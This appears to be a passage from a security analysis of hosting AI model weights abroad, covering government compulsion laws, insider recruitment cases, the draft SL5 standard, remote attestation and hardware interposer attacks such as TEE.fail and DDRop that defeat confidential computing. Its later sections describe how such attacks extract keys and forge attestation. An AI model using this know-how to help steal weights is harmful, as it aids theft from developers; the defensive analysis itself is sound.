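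The American government objected. Tulsi Gabbard, then Director of National Intelligence, ordered a legal review, and President Trump compared the demand to something you hear about in China. Telecompaper's *Apple files complaint against UK govt use of secret orders*, citing the *Financial Times*, says the Home Office dropped the first notice under this pressure and then issued a second covering only British users. Constantin (2026), in *Apple fights the UK's narrowed iCloud backdoor order*, describes the result as a narrower demand rather than a retreat.

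The legal challenges went to the Investigatory Powers Tribunal, a court that hears national security cases. The campaign groups Privacy International and Liberty and two individuals filed theirs in March 2025. Apple filed a new complaint against the second notice in July 2026. The government would neither confirm nor deny that any notice existed. *Apple Challenges UK Secrecy Over iCloud Encryption Order* (Levytam, 2026) covers the September hearing where Apple challenged this position.

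On 19 November 2026, the Investigatory Powers Tribunal ruled against the government on secrecy in *Apple Inc -v- Home Secretary and others* (2026). Its three judges stated that the government "has given Apple a technical capability notice". According to *UK secrecy over the Apple technical capability notice* (2026), the judges inferred that officials had authorised the briefings behind several newspaper reports, so hostile states would learn little if the notice were confirmed.

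The judges kept the contents of the notice secret and didn't decide whether it was lawful. The parties are aiming for a hearing on that question in the first half of 2027. Apple argues that the Act can't be used to regulate the security features a company offers its customers, and that the notice interferes with human rights more than its aim requires. The government says Apple has been able to help for years and that the notice only makes it "maintain the ability" to do so.

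The power Britain used to seek its citizens' backups from Apple could also affect how a developer protects weights, although nobody has suggested that Britain wanted Apple's trade secrets. A capability notice can require an operator to remove encryption that it, or someone acting on its behalf, has applied. If an operator encrypts a developer's weights, a notice might require it to remain able to decrypt them in case an agency gets a warrant. Under the 2024 amendments, the government can also require operators to warn it before they make changes that would reduce its access, which could include a security upgrade.

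The case also went better for Apple than a similar one might go for an AI developer. Apple received the notice itself, could stay in the market by giving up one feature, and had the White House's support. If the British government served a notice on a cloud company instead, that company couldn't tell the developer without a minister's permission. A court didn't confirm that Apple's notice existed until 21 months after the first press report, and a government that wanted a copy of model weights would have had one long before then.

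### Whether the text or the practice predicts compulsion

All of this assumes that reading statutes helps predict what governments do. The longest argument about that assumption concerns China's intelligence law, but it matters for other countries too.

Tanner notes that earlier Chinese security laws mostly required people to protect the state from spies, whereas the 2017 law created duties to help with intelligence gathering. The law authorises punishment for "obstructing" intelligence work without distinguishing that from failing to help. It also provides no way to suspend an improper demand, which Tanner contrasts with the United States, where companies have sued over such requests. NCSC (2023), the US government's counterintelligence centre, similarly warned that China's newer security laws expand the state's legal grounds for accessing data held by American firms in China.

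Carlsson (2025), in *Kinas underrättelselag*, gives the law's text much less importance, arguing that the law confirmed existing practice. On this account, people and companies in China find it hard to refuse the authorities because the courts are part of the party-state, and the obligation comes from power and custom rather than from any statute. The Government of Canada's *China’s intelligence law and the country’s future intelligence competitions* also treats the law as the first official authorisation of work that the agencies were already doing.

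The two sides also disagree about why the wording changed. A May 2017 draft listed enterprises and social organisations among those who had to help, while the final version lists only "organisations" and citizens. Tanner thinks the drafters had to soften the demand, but Carlsson thinks they chose the broader word to cover every kind of organisation. On Carlsson's reading, the duty to help applies to a foreign company's Chinese branch but not to its parent abroad, though the parent's exemption would give little protection if the branch held the weights. On that reading, the duty may also apply to the foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies.

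A related dispute concerned Huawei, the Chinese telecoms manufacturer. In 2018 two lawyers at Zhong Lun, a Chinese law firm, gave American regulators an opinion that Chinese law didn't authorise the state to make Huawei plant backdoors. Donald Clarke, an American scholar of Chinese law, replied in 2019 that a company couldn't rely on those legal limits if the Chinese Communist Party wanted something from it. His objection doesn't depend on whether the lawyers read the statutes correctly.

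The disagreement affects what a developer should watch. If the government's power to make demands depends on the text of the law, repealing Article 7 would make China safer, and a country with no such article is already safer. But if that power depends on what happens in practice, repeal would change almost nothing, and the useful evidence is whether anyone has refused a demand without being punished.

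American history has evidence for both views. FISA didn't stop the Bush administration from collecting communications outside its procedures for years after September 2001; the administration thought those procedures were too slow. More recently, the wording of the law did constrain the government. In 2022 the surveillance court ruled that one company didn't meet the definition of a provider under section 702, and an appeal court agreed. *The New York Times* later reported that the company ran a data centre. After the rulings, the government went to Congress, which widened the definition in 2024.

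The view that a government's practice predicts compulsion better than the text of its laws seems right about China but wrong as a general rule. The text predicts compulsion fairly well where a company can take a security agency to court and sometimes win, as it can in Britain and the United States, though the process is slow and mostly secret. There is no public case of a company winning against China's state security organs, and Carlsson's explanation makes one unlikely. In a country like that, a narrowly worded law shouldn't reassure anyone, and it makes more sense to ask how much the government would want the weights. The same is true of pressure on individual employees in any country, because the law on corporate duties doesn't cover it.

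The evidence on practice has a weakness, though, because there is no public count of secret demands. A claim that a government has always made them is nearly as hard to verify as a claim that it never has. A developer that cares about practice should ask operators already in the country what demands they have received, and should treat a refusal to answer as information too.

### Methods that already exist

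Companies that move personal data out of Europe have done similar work for years. In July 2020, in *Schrems II*, the EU's Court of Justice struck down a data-transfer arrangement with the United States, partly because section 702 let officials collect more than was strictly necessary and gave Europeans no effective remedy. Since then, companies that rely on standard contract terms have had to carry out a transfer impact assessment to determine whether the destination country's laws would undermine the contract's promises.

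In 2021 the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's privacy regulators, set out steps for companies that transfer data abroad. A company maps its transfers, identifies the legal basis for each, examines the destination country's law and practice, adds safeguards where it finds problems, completes any formalities and repeats the process periodically. It may go ahead despite a troubling law if it can document that officials don't apply the law to its kind of data, but never having received a government request isn't enough evidence on its own.

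The Board also said it could not think of a technical measure that would protect data from an overreaching government when a cloud service has to process that data in readable form. Weights on a serving machine pose much the same problem, because the chips can't run the model on encrypted weights at a useful speed.

A developer can adapt the method. The privacy version tests whether people's rights stay protected, while a developer needs to know whether officials could obtain a working copy of the model. The assessment should also cover search, seizure and requisition, which privacy lawyers often leave out because they are mainly worried about surveillance.

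The OECD's declaration on government access to personal data held by companies offers a shorter checklist. The OECD's 38 members and the EU adopted it in December 2022. Its seven principles cover the legal basis for access, legitimate aims, prior approval, data handling, transparency, oversight and redress. The declaration isn't binding and doesn't deal with trade secrets, but signing it is mild evidence that a government accepts limits on its own access. The members include Britain, Australia and the United States but not China, India or the UAE, so the declaration doesn't help compare India with the UAE as hosts.

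Japan's privacy regulator, the Personal Information Protection Commission, has published studies of individual countries. According to Hamamoto's account of the China study, updated in February 2025, the regulator found five safeguards missing from the National Intelligence Law and two other laws: limits or procedures for access, a restriction to what a stated purpose requires, independent approval, controls on handling the data afterwards, and transparency. Checking for these safeguards would be a good first screen for any country.

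The Japanese regulator's study of the United States found no laws of concern, but Hamamoto searched the full document and found no mention of the CLOUD Act or FISA, the two main US access laws. The study used information from October 2021 and covered only statutes that its contractors had picked as representative. By then, Europe's highest court had already ruled that section 702 of FISA failed European standards. A developer that relied on the study would have cleared the United States without considering either law. It is safer for developers to use the regulator's questions but research the answers themselves.

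## Limiting what local staff and officials on site can reach

Officials who want a company's weights can approach someone who works in the building instead of serving an order on the company. What they gain depends on what that person can reach, and a developer has far more control over that than over the host country's laws.

### Who comes into the building

A data centre has few workers for its size, but they work for many different companies. On a rented site, the AI developer may not know most of their names.

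| Person | Usual reason for coming | Within reach |
|---|---|---|
| Technician | Replacing failed drives, memory, chips and cables | Open machines, removed drives, ports for a keyboard and screen |
| Guard | Checking badges, patrolling, watching cameras | Doors, keys, often the badge system and the recordings |
| Cleaner | Keeping dust out of the halls | The outside of the racks and anything left unlocked |
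| Electrician or cooling engineer | Maintaining power and cooling | Plant rooms, cable routes, sometimes the machine halls |
| Vendor's engineer | Repairs under warranty | One product, often opened up, with the vendor's own laptop |
| Inspector | Enforcing fire, labour, tax or telecoms rules | Whatever the law allows, sometimes without notice |

Technicians have the most opportunity to reach the weights. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model on 16,384 GPUs, it counted 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, most of them from hardware faults. Not every fault needs a visit, but in a large region somebody will open a machine on most days, so one more visit won't stand out. A failed drive may still hold weights, so a careful operator destroys it on site instead of returning it under warranty.

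Guards rarely touch servers, but they decide who else can, and they may control the recordings of that access. Inspectors are the hardest to manage because the company usually can't refuse them entry, so an intelligence officer with a fire inspector's papers would be difficult to turn away.

### Touching a machine and logging in to it

Physical access means being able to touch the machine, while administrative access means being able to log in with enough rights to read its files or change its software. If the operator encrypts its drives and keeps the keys elsewhere, a technician who steals a drive gets data they can't read. But on an ordinary server, an administrator can copy the weights in readable form from another continent without anyone in the building noticing.

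Administrative access is therefore usually more dangerous than physical access, but a developer can move it out of the host country. Someone on site has to change the drives, while administrators can log in from elsewhere.

In practice the two kinds of access overlap. A technician can often plug a keyboard into a server. Most servers also contain a management controller, a small separate computer that can restart the machine or load other software on it. Many data centres sell a "remote hands" service, in which a technician types commands dictated by a distant administrator. Unless the operator closes off the ports, keeps the controllers on a network that building staff can't use and forbids dictated commands, its technicians have some administrative access even if they aren't meant to. Someone left alone with an open machine might also attack the hardware, which requires different defences.

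### How a government gets to an employee

A government can recruit an employee, threaten one, give one a secret order, or have a say in who gets the job.

The best-documented case of a government recruiting a company's employees involves Saudi Arabia and Twitter. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Two Former Twitter Employees and a Saudi National Charged*, Saudi officials and a go-between persuaded two employees in 2014 and 2015 to look up phone numbers, IP addresses and other private details of the government's critics.

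One of them, Ahmad Abouammo, managed Twitter's media partnerships in the Middle East and North Africa. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Former Twitter Employee Sentenced to 42 Months in Federal Prison* reports that his pay consisted of two payments of $100,000, the second after he had left the company, and a watch that he later advertised for $42,000. A jury convicted him in August 2022 of acting as a foreign agent, among other crimes. In June 2026 the Supreme Court overturned his conviction for falsifying a document, because prosecutors had tried him in the wrong state. The Star-Telegram's *US Supreme Court overturns ex-Twitter employee's obstruction conviction in Saudi spy case* reports that the ruling didn't affect the other counts. He had left prison a year before the ruling.

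The other, Ali Alzabarah, is the closer parallel for model weights because he was a site reliability engineer, responsible for keeping a service running. At an AI company, someone in that job might well have administrative access to the serving machines. The Register (2019), citing court documents, reports that he took the records of more than 6,000 accounts, starting within a week of returning from a meeting with a Saudi official in Washington. WNYC's *2 Former Twitter Employees Charged With Spying For Saudi Arabia* dates the alleged access from May to November 2015. He left the United States the day after Twitter confronted him. No court has tried him, so the charges remain allegations.

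Recruiting an insider costs far less than producing the weights. Abouammo's watch and payments came to $242,000, well under 1% of the cost of training a frontier model.

Threats take a government even less effort. In 2021 Russia wanted Apple and Google to remove opposition politician Alexei Navalny's app, which told voters which candidates had the best chance of beating the ruling party. Meduza (2021) reports that on 19 August the internet regulator ordered the companies to disable the app, and on 16 September it threatened them with massive fines. A senior legislator said the companies' staff could face criminal charges, according to Fortune (2021). Both companies had removed the app by 17 September.

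The Russian journalists Soldatov and Borogan relay *The Washington Post*'s account of what happened in private. Agents of the FSB, Russia's security service, visited the home of Google's top executive in Moscow and told her to have the app removed within 24 hours or go to prison. Google moved her to a hotel, but the agents came to her room, and the app was gone within hours. Apple's main representative in Moscow had a similar experience.

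Russia had also made sure that there would be local employees to threaten. Miller and Menn (2022) report in *Putin's prewar moves against U.S. tech giants laid groundwork for crackdown* that it ordered 13 of the largest technology companies to keep employees in the country. The measure became popularly known as the "hostage law", according to Fox Business' *Russian agents threaten Google, Apple representatives with prison time*.

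The agents only had to frighten the people at headquarters who could remove the app, so it didn't matter whether the executive could remove it herself. Taking passwords away from local staff therefore doesn't stop this kind of pressure, but it does mean that headquarters would have to decide to hand over the weights. Unlike removing an app, handing over weights can't be undone, because the company can't take back a copy of a model. A developer should decide in advance what it would do and how it would get its people and their families out, because it may have only a day.

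Secret orders to individual employees are harder to document, but some countries' laws allow them. The duty to help in China's intelligence law applies to citizens as well as organisations, so an official can go straight to a technician. India's section 69 covers anyone in charge of a computer, which could include an individual administrator. In Britain, when several people in a company hold an encryption key, officials normally have to serve a notice for it on a senior officer, but they can serve someone more junior if going to the senior officer would defeat the purpose. An employee who breaks a secrecy requirement in the notice can get up to five years in prison. Critics of Australia's Assistance and Access Act feared that it would also allow secret orders to employees. The government replied that notices go to companies, and in 2020 the official who reviews security laws recommended making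 that explicit in the Act.

There seems to be no public case of a government secretly ordering an individual employee to copy something without the employer's knowledge, though a successful order would leave little trace. The nearest case is probably Brazil's 2016 arrest of Diego Dzodan, Facebook's vice-president for Latin America. According to the Center for European Policy Analysis, a US think tank, police arrested him because he refused to hand over WhatsApp data, and he spent 24 hours in jail. However, the authorities acted openly, and they wanted data from the company rather than covert help from him.

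A company can obey a secret government order without most of its staff knowing. Reuters reported in October 2016 that Yahoo had scanned its users' incoming email the year before to comply with a classified US demand. According to the report, Yahoo's own security team found the scanning software and at first thought hackers had installed it. Yahoo called the report misleading.

The evidence for state-imposed hiring is an allegation. In 2022 Peiter Zatko, Twitter's former head of security, filed a complaint with American regulators in which, according to The Wire, he alleged that India "forced Twitter to hire specific individual(s) who were government agents". He said Twitter's weak internal controls would have given them access to large amounts of sensitive data. A person familiar with the matter told *The Washington Post* that the employee was "probably an agent", and a company source told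 Reuters, in a report carried by Dawn, that the claim had come up inside Twitter before. NDTV reports that Twitter officials denied the allegation before an Indian parliamentary panel. No public investigation seems to have settled the question.

Jack Dorsey, Twitter's co-founder, made a separate claim in 2023 that India had threatened to raid employees' homes and had done so. DW's *India denies threat to shut down Twitter* (2023) quotes a deputy minister calling Dorsey's account of Indian threats an "outright lie". Neither claim is well enough supported to count heavily against India as a host, but imposed hiring is worth planning for in any country, because most background checks would not help if the employer had to hire a candidate it knew was a risk.

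### Taking power away from any one person

The controls below work best in roughly this order, because the later ones depend on the earlier ones.

An operator begins by separating roles. Nobody should be able to both enter the machine hall and log in to the machines. The person who requests access shouldn't be the one who approves it, and the logs should go to a team in another country that neither the requester nor the approver can influence. Permissions should also expire. For example, a technician replacing a failed drive gets access to one rack for an hour, and an administrator gets rights for one task.

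The two-person rule requires two authorised people for sensitive work. Suppose, for illustration, that a government has a 2% chance of recruiting each of ten technicians at a site. It then has about an 18% chance of recruiting at least one, but only about a 1.6% chance of recruiting two or more. These figures assume that the recruitments are independent. If officials can threaten all ten technicians in the same week, or choose whom the contractor hires, getting a second person is hardly more difficult than getting the first. The rule protects much better when the two people aren't subject to the same government, for instance when a local technician does the work and a colleague abroad has to approve each step.

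Everyone else needs an escort who understands the work well enough to notice tampering, such as someone installing a listening device that looks like a memory module. Inspectors need an escort too, even if the company can't keep them out, because the escort can record which machines they touched and call a lawyer. If officials insist on being alone with a machine, the operator should revoke that machine's keys and never put it back into service.

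With remote administration, only staff outside the country have logins. Local employees can then truthfully tell an official that they can't reach the weights, which may protect them as well as the model. But remote administration requires a permanent connection into the region that attackers anywhere can try to use, so the developer needs to limit which machines can connect and what they can do. Some customers and governments also insist on local administrators, especially when a locally owned company runs the site. Finally, the government of the country where remote administrators live can put pressure on them.

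Expatriate staffing is the most expensive control and probably the most overrated. An engineer on a two-year posting may have no family in the host country and fewer ties that officials could exploit. But host-country law applies to foreigners too, and the government can refuse them visas or arrest them. China held two Canadians, Michael Kovrig and Michael Spavor, from December 2018 to September 2021, after Canada arrested a Huawei executive. Hiring quotas can also restrict expatriate staffing. In 2022 the UAE began requiring private companies with at least 50 employees to raise the share of Emiratis in skilled jobs by two percentage points a year. Expatriates are most useful as the second person in a pair, which requires only a handful of them.

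### What the draft SL5 rules would require

*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed proposal for applying such controls to AI. Version 0.1 was published in March 2026 for a task force that includes security staff from AI companies, government specialists and data centre firms. It covers those measures for reaching SL5, RAND's highest security level, that take years to prepare.

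The draft puts every system that can reach protected weights inside a "Red Zone", a hardened area with interlocking double doors. Companies grade jobs into five levels of sensitivity, and only people cleared for the top level may enter the zone without an escort. Two authorised people must be present at all times. Everyone else, including vendors and staff at the second-highest level, needs a continuous escort with top-level clearance, and someone logs everything they do.

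This would take a lot of people. A week has 168 hours, so covering one position around the clock takes about five full-time employees, allowing for leave and training. Two positions take about ten, not counting anyone needed to escort visitors. At each new site, the developer would have to find or send about ten people whom it trusts with its most valuable asset.

The systems with direct access to the weights form a "weight enclave", which must be in a single facility. A developer could still have enclaves in several countries, but each would need its own walls and trusted staff. Sensitive operations on weights would need approval from two people, at least one of them cleared for the top level, and the draft suggests splitting cryptographic secrets so that neither can act alone. It also caps how fast data can physically leave an enclave, so copying the weights out over the network would take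 a long time. Larger transfers must go on encrypted physical media, so weights would probably have to reach a new site that way.

An ordinary inference region couldn't meet the SL5 standard as written, because customers need to reach the region over the internet and the SL5 network has no outside connections. The network is meant for training and internal use, and the drafters expect more of the most capable models' value to come from internal research than from customers. A commercial region can adopt the standard's rules on physical access and personnel, but it still wouldn't meet SL5.

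Thiergart and colleagues are also unsure whether a private company can vet people well enough. They suggest that developers may need a government's help, through classified contracts, shared information or new legal powers. It isn't obvious which government could help with a region abroad, because the home government may know little about a local technician and the host government may itself be a threat to the weights.

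### How the United States builds secure rooms abroad

The SL5 draft borrows from the rules for building sensitive compartmented information facilities (SCIFs), the rooms where the American government handles its most sensitive intelligence.

The Office of the Director of National Intelligence's *Physical and Technical Security Standards for Sensitive Compartmented Information Facilities* (2010) sets stricter rules for facilities abroad. It requires them to have layered security "due to increased threat", meaning extra barriers or controls that make it more likely that someone detects an intruder before they reach the room. For facilities inside the United States, it allows lighter construction and slower responses to alarms if such layers are in place.

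The detailed requirements also depend on the country. The National Counterintelligence and Security Center's *Technical Specifications for Construction and Management of Sensitive Compartmented Information Facilities* (2020) sorts overseas buildings into three categories by the State Department's rating of the threat from technical spying. Builders in an unrated city use the rating for the nearest rated city in the same country. The table gives the rules for sites outside embassies and other diplomatic compounds.

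| Category | Threat rating | Who finishes the walls and trim | When surveillance of uncleared workers begins |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | Critical or high, in a vulnerable building | Americans with Top Secret clearance | When work starts on the room, adjoining areas or main utilities |
| II | High, in a less vulnerable building | Americans with Top Secret clearance | When work starts on the room, adjoining areas or main utilities |
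| III | Low or medium | Americans with Secret clearance | When work starts on the room or main utilities |

Finishing work gets so much attention because it includes closing up the walls, when someone could easily hide a device. American citizens and firms also do the general construction, although officials can approve foreign builders on military sites. Workers from countries that have a critical technical threat rating or are on a State Department list of prohibited countries can't take part at all. Local guards may search uncleared workers and their bags under American supervision, but can't go onto the site without an escort.

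The rules also cover buying building materials such as plasterboard. In low- and medium-threat countries, cleared Americans may pick up to 35% of the materials at random from general stock. In the higher threat categories, the limit is 25% unless they can inspect each item. For materials that nobody can inspect, buyers choose from the shelf without telling the supplier what the purchase is for, and avoid returning to the same shop too often. The National Counterintelligence and Security Center issued a revised version of the rules in July 2021, so anyone copying the details should use that version.

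The closest parallel for a data centre is the rule on "open storage", which means leaving secret material outside a safe. Abroad, the government allows open storage only where cleared Americans are present around the clock, and it tries to avoid it altogether in the two higher categories. Weights on a serving machine are always in something like open storage, because nobody can lock them in a safe while the model is running.

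These rules are decent evidence that experienced security officials think being abroad adds risk, even in friendly countries. They don't show how much risk it adds, because the officials were protecting state secrets and had good reason to be cautious. The rules also apply to every foreign country, so by the same logic a French developer would consider Virginia riskier than France.

A company can't copy the whole of an embassy's security arrangement. International law protects embassies, but not commercial data centres, from entry by the host country's police. American officials can also staff a secure room entirely with their own cleared citizens, while a data centre depends on a stream of local contractors. Layers of security give the occupants time to notice that someone is coming, but that time helps only if they can act, for example by revoking the keys.

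### Where the law limits vetting

Even the American rules defer to local law on background checks, requiring uncleared construction workers to provide personal details and fingerprints only "as allowed by local laws". When foreigners work on a site, the security manager also checks the files of the host country's own agencies. Those files might identify a thief, but if the host government had recruited one of the workers, it would be unlikely to disclose it. The American manager can also check the CIA's records, which a private company can't do.

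Private employers have even less freedom to screen staff. In the EU, the GDPR lets companies process data on criminal convictions only under official control or where EU or national law specifically allows it, so the questions an operator may ask a technician can differ between Dublin and Frankfurt. An employee's consent doesn't solve the problem, because European regulators doubt that people can freely refuse a request from their employer. In the US, a 1988 federal law bars most private employers from using lie detectors.

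Monitoring people after they start work can be just as difficult. In *Bărbulescu v. Romania* (2017), the European Court of Human Rights found that Romania had failed to protect an engineer whose employer read his private messages without properly warning him that it might. In Germany, a works council, which represents the staff, has a say over any technical system that can monitor their behaviour or performance, so the operator of a German site may have to negotiate with it over the logs used to detect insiders.

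A developer that quietly refuses to hire locals could break the law and lose the host country's goodwill. American employers generally can't hire only citizens unless a law, regulation or government contract requires it, and many countries ban discrimination by national or ethnic origin. It is usually safer to restrict access by job, so that no one at the site has administrative access, regardless of nationality.

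To work within these limits, the SL5 draft proposes a long disclosure form modelled on the one for American security clearances, with checks that use only sources a private company can lawfully consult. People at the top level would repeat the screening every 13 months and accept restrictions on what they do after leaving. Some countries won't allow all of this. Where the law rules out checks that a job would require at home, the developer should reduce what people in that job can reach.

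### Staff at home get recruited too

A good objection to this concern about local staff is that the Saudi case happened in California. Abouammo worked in Twitter's San Francisco office and Alzabarah in the Bay Area, so refusing to open a data centre in Saudi Arabia wouldn't have stopped either of them. *Twitter had Indian and Chinese agents, alleges whistle-blower Peiter Zatko* (Associated Press, 2022) reports that Zatko also told the US Senate that Twitter had at least one Chinese intelligence agent on its payroll. That claim is also unproven, but China blocks Twitter, so an agent at the company wouldn't have needed a Chinese region to get in.

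The objection is right about recruitment, because a government with money and patience can approach employees anywhere. The most useful ones usually work at headquarters, where they write the serving software and manage the keys. A technician in a new region who can only change drives is a less useful target. Recruitment alone is therefore a weak reason to refuse to host weights in a country, and developers that worry about it should probably spend more on controls at home.

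It is less persuasive about the other routes. A government can threaten an engineer abroad if the engineer's parents still live under its control, but it can't easily send agents to a hotel room in San Francisco. A government generally needs power over the place where people work to jail an employee, enforce a secret order or dictate whom a site hires. The home government has that power over headquarters, as the Yahoo report suggests, and opening a region gives a second government the same power over whoever works there.

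The consequences for the employee also differ. Twitter could confront Alzabarah because he worked in its own offices, and the FBI went on to investigate both men. Abouammo went to prison, which should deter other employees. When a host government recruits a technician in its own country, the local police won't investigate, so the technician already has the safety that Alzabarah had to flee to get.

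The extra risk from local staff depends heavily on what the developer lets them do. If they only guard doors and work in pairs to replace parts, and people elsewhere hold every login, the host country gains some potential hostages and some chances to tamper with hardware, but no one it can order to copy the weights. If local engineers administer the machines, the host can order them to copy the weights, and background checks won't offset that risk.

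## Protecting weights in a building the host can enter

A host government can send people to the machines even if nobody in the country can log in to them. Encryption mostly determines what those people can take, and it protects a machine far better when it is switched off than when it is running.

### Where the weights are readable

Weights usually reach a new region as encrypted files, sent over a network or on couriered drives, and a careful operator also encrypts them in storage. Someone who records the transfer gets data that looks random. No known computer could guess the key, even if it is only 32 bytes long.

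A server must decrypt the weights to run the model. On an ordinary server, the decrypted weights pass through main memory, cross a link to the GPUs and stay in GPU memory while the model is in use. An administrator can read them along the way, and so can someone who attaches recording equipment to the link. *CloakLM* (Jain, Go and Mahajan, 2026) cites an earlier attack, Hermes, that reconstructed a neural network exactly from the link traffic alone.

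Confidential computing closes most of these gaps. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes a system in which the main processor runs the developer's software in a virtual machine with encrypted memory, and the operator's software never holds the keys. The links from the processor to the GPUs, and between the GPUs, also carry encrypted data.

The same paper describes the weights as protected in GPU memory, but Jain and colleagues point out that the memory holds them unencrypted and that the chip only blocks unauthorised programs from reading them. Someone with probes on the memory could in principle read the weights directly. That would be difficult because the memory is inside the same package as the GPU, and nobody seems to have publicly demonstrated it on a large model.

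Many regions don't have even this. Jain and colleagues say that confidential computing adds a delay of roughly 10 to 20% and that most inference still runs without it. Cloud companies also tend to sell it as protection for customers' data. Pattern Labs and Anthropic treat protecting the data and the model as separate aspects of confidential inference, so a developer should check that an offer covers the model.

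### Keeping the keys abroad

Before the developer sends a key, it needs evidence that the distant machine really has these protections. Remote attestation provides that evidence. The exchange goes roughly like this:

1. A serving machine starts, and its processor creates a protected virtual machine.
2. The processor computes a fingerprint of the software loaded there and signs it with a key that traces back to the manufacturer. The GPU produces a signed report about itself.
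3. The machine sends both reports to a key service that the developer runs in another country.
4. The key service checks the signatures and compares the fingerprint with a list of approved software.
5. If everything matches, the service sends the key for the weights, encrypted so that only that virtual machine can open it.
6. The virtual machine decrypts the weights and loads them onto the GPUs.

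If the developer's control over the decryption keys works, nobody in the host country ever holds a usable key, and the developer can refuse the next key request whenever it becomes suspicious. But refusing a key does not protect weights that a running machine has already decrypted. The developer can therefore make the software renew its permission every hour or so and wipe the weights if no answer comes. However, a damaged undersea cable could then block renewals and take the model offline in that region.

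Attestation also depends on people outside the building. A government might order one of them to release a key or approve altered software. The signatures are also only as trustworthy as the chipmakers. Intel, AMD and Nvidia are all American, so a French developer with machines in Virginia would rely on companies under the host government's jurisdiction.

### A raid that cuts the power

Suppose police arrive without warning, switch off the racks and take them away. If the operator encrypted the drives and the keys are abroad, the host has the chips but cannot read the files.

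Memory chips keep their contents briefly after losing power. In 2008, researchers at Princeton and elsewhere recovered encryption keys from ordinary memory chips seconds after a power cut, and minutes after it if they cooled the chips first. The same attack on main memory might recover the key for the drives, unless the machine uses confidential computing, in which case the attack yields only encrypted data.

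In July 2016 Private Internet Access, an American VPN company, said it believed the Russian authorities had seized some of its servers without notice. It said it kept no logs of its customers' activity, so the servers held none. It then left Russia and replaced its certificates, presumably in case someone used keys from the servers to impersonate it.

Turkish investigators seized an ExpressVPN server to find out who had deleted online accounts belonging to the gunman who killed the Russian ambassador, Andrei Karlov, in December 2016. ExpressVPN said in 2017 that the inspection had confirmed the company kept no logs.

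Both accounts come from companies that sell privacy, but they are plausible, because officials can't extract records that nobody kept. In 2021, by contrast, the Canadian company Windscribe admitted that it hadn't encrypted two servers that the Ukrainian authorities had seized, and that they contained one of its private keys.

An AI developer has to keep the weights on the machine, so it can't protect itself by storing nothing there. It can, however, avoid the mistake of the VPN provider Windscribe, which left servers unencrypted. The most likely failures in a raid are mundane, such as an unencrypted drive, a spare copy on a test server, or a key that an engineer stored locally so that machines would restart faster.

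A raid is also hard to miss. The VPN companies found out and reacted, and an AI developer could stop releasing keys within minutes. Officials who understand this have a good reason to leave the power on, since a machine that restarts would need the keys again. A modern AI rack can draw more than 100 kilowatts and needs liquid cooling, so the police are unlikely to move one while it's running, but they can lock the doors and bring their experts to the machines.

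### Quiet access while the machines keep running

The host is in a much better position if the developer doesn't know it is inside the building. The weights then stay decrypted in the GPUs, the key service keeps answering requests, and each new model the developer sends to the region also comes within reach. Officials can buy the same type of server, practise on it for a year, and wait until they have a working method before touching the developer's machines.

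Access to a server through its data centre can go unnoticed for a long time. In March 2018 an intruder used a remote management system that a data centre in Finland had installed to get into a server NordVPN rented there. NordVPN said it hadn't known about the system, and it learned of the intrusion only about a year later. Nobody has publicly tied the break-in to a government, but a host government could ask a data centre for the same kind of access.

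Confidential computing is meant to protect the weights even in a building the host can enter, because it is designed for cases where the operator may be hostile. Its protection depends on how well it resists an attacker who can open the machine.

### Cheap attacks on expensive servers

In the autumn of 2025, researchers published three attacks that defeat confidential computing with cheap equipment. WireTap and TEE.fail came from a team at Georgia Tech and Purdue, and Battering RAM came from KU Leuven and two British universities. *DDRop*, by De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, described a fourth in September 2026.

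All four attacks use an interposer, a small circuit board that an attacker installs between a memory module and its slot. The targets are Intel's SGX, which protects single programs, and two newer products, Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP, which protect whole virtual machines.

| Attack | Type of memory | Cost of equipment | What the researchers obtained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM (2025) | DDR4 | About $50 | Readable data from SGX; a way around attestation on AMD servers |
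| WireTap (2025) | DDR4 | Up to $1,000 | An attestation key from SGX |
| TEE.fail (2025) | DDR5 | Under $1,000 | Attestation keys from fully updated Intel servers; signing keys from a protected AMD virtual machine |
| DDRop (2026) | DDR5 | $159 in parts | Readable memory from a protected TDX virtual machine; forged TDX attestation reports |

Current servers use DDR5 memory, so the last two attacks matter more for a new region. Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) note in *TEE.fail* that earlier work had put the cost of such a setup at around $170,000. They built theirs with second-hand equipment, tweezers and a soldering iron.

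The physical access can be brief. De Meulemeester and colleagues say their board takes minutes to install and the rest of the attack happens in software. Schneier (2025), in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, relays a description of TEE.fail as a three-minute attack. The attacker also needs control of the server's operating system, which would stop many technicians acting alone but not a host that has the operator's cooperation. De Meulemeester and colleagues list access compelled by law enforcement or a government among the realistic routes for an attack, alongside insiders and tampering during delivery.

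These attacks exploit compromises that chipmakers made to encrypt very large memories quickly. On the affected servers, the same data at the same address always produces the same encrypted text, so someone who watches long enough can build a dictionary matching encrypted text to data and use it to work out secrets. According to Chuang and colleagues, Intel's older design for PCs avoided this weakness but could encrypt only 512 megabytes, while the server version can encrypt a terabyte.

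DDRop exploits a different gap, which is that the processor can't check whether encrypted memory is up to date. The board drops some memory updates, so the processor keeps using old data that the attacker chose. The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026) reports that the researchers could copy a protected machine's memory in readable form and then restore the original data, leaving no sign of tampering. An optional TDX setting prevents that, but not the forged attestation reports.

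### What the chipmakers replied

Intel and AMD don't dispute the 2025 results, but say they never promised to stop physical attacks. In *TEE.fail* (2025), Intel says the research doesn't change its earlier statement that such attacks are out of scope. In *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025), AMD says it plans no mitigations, for the same reason. SecurityWeek describes a similar lack of concern about Battering RAM. Chuang and colleagues report that Intel told them an update couldn't fix the memory encryption on existing processors.

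Intel also plans to phase out SGX in favour of TDX, according to Tom's Hardware's *Intel to phase out SGX after Xeon Diamond Rapids*, but TEE.fail and DDRop both work against TDX. The draft SL5 standard says commercial threat models for AI accelerators also exclude physical attacks.

The exclusion makes sense for a bank that rents servers from a cloud company it trusts to guard the building. *TEE Anchor* (2026) argues that closely guarded data centres are more resistant because an attacker has to install a board on the machine. But the guards work under the host country's law. If the host is the attacker, the building's security may even help it by keeping out anyone who might notice the attack.

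### From a forged report to a working copy

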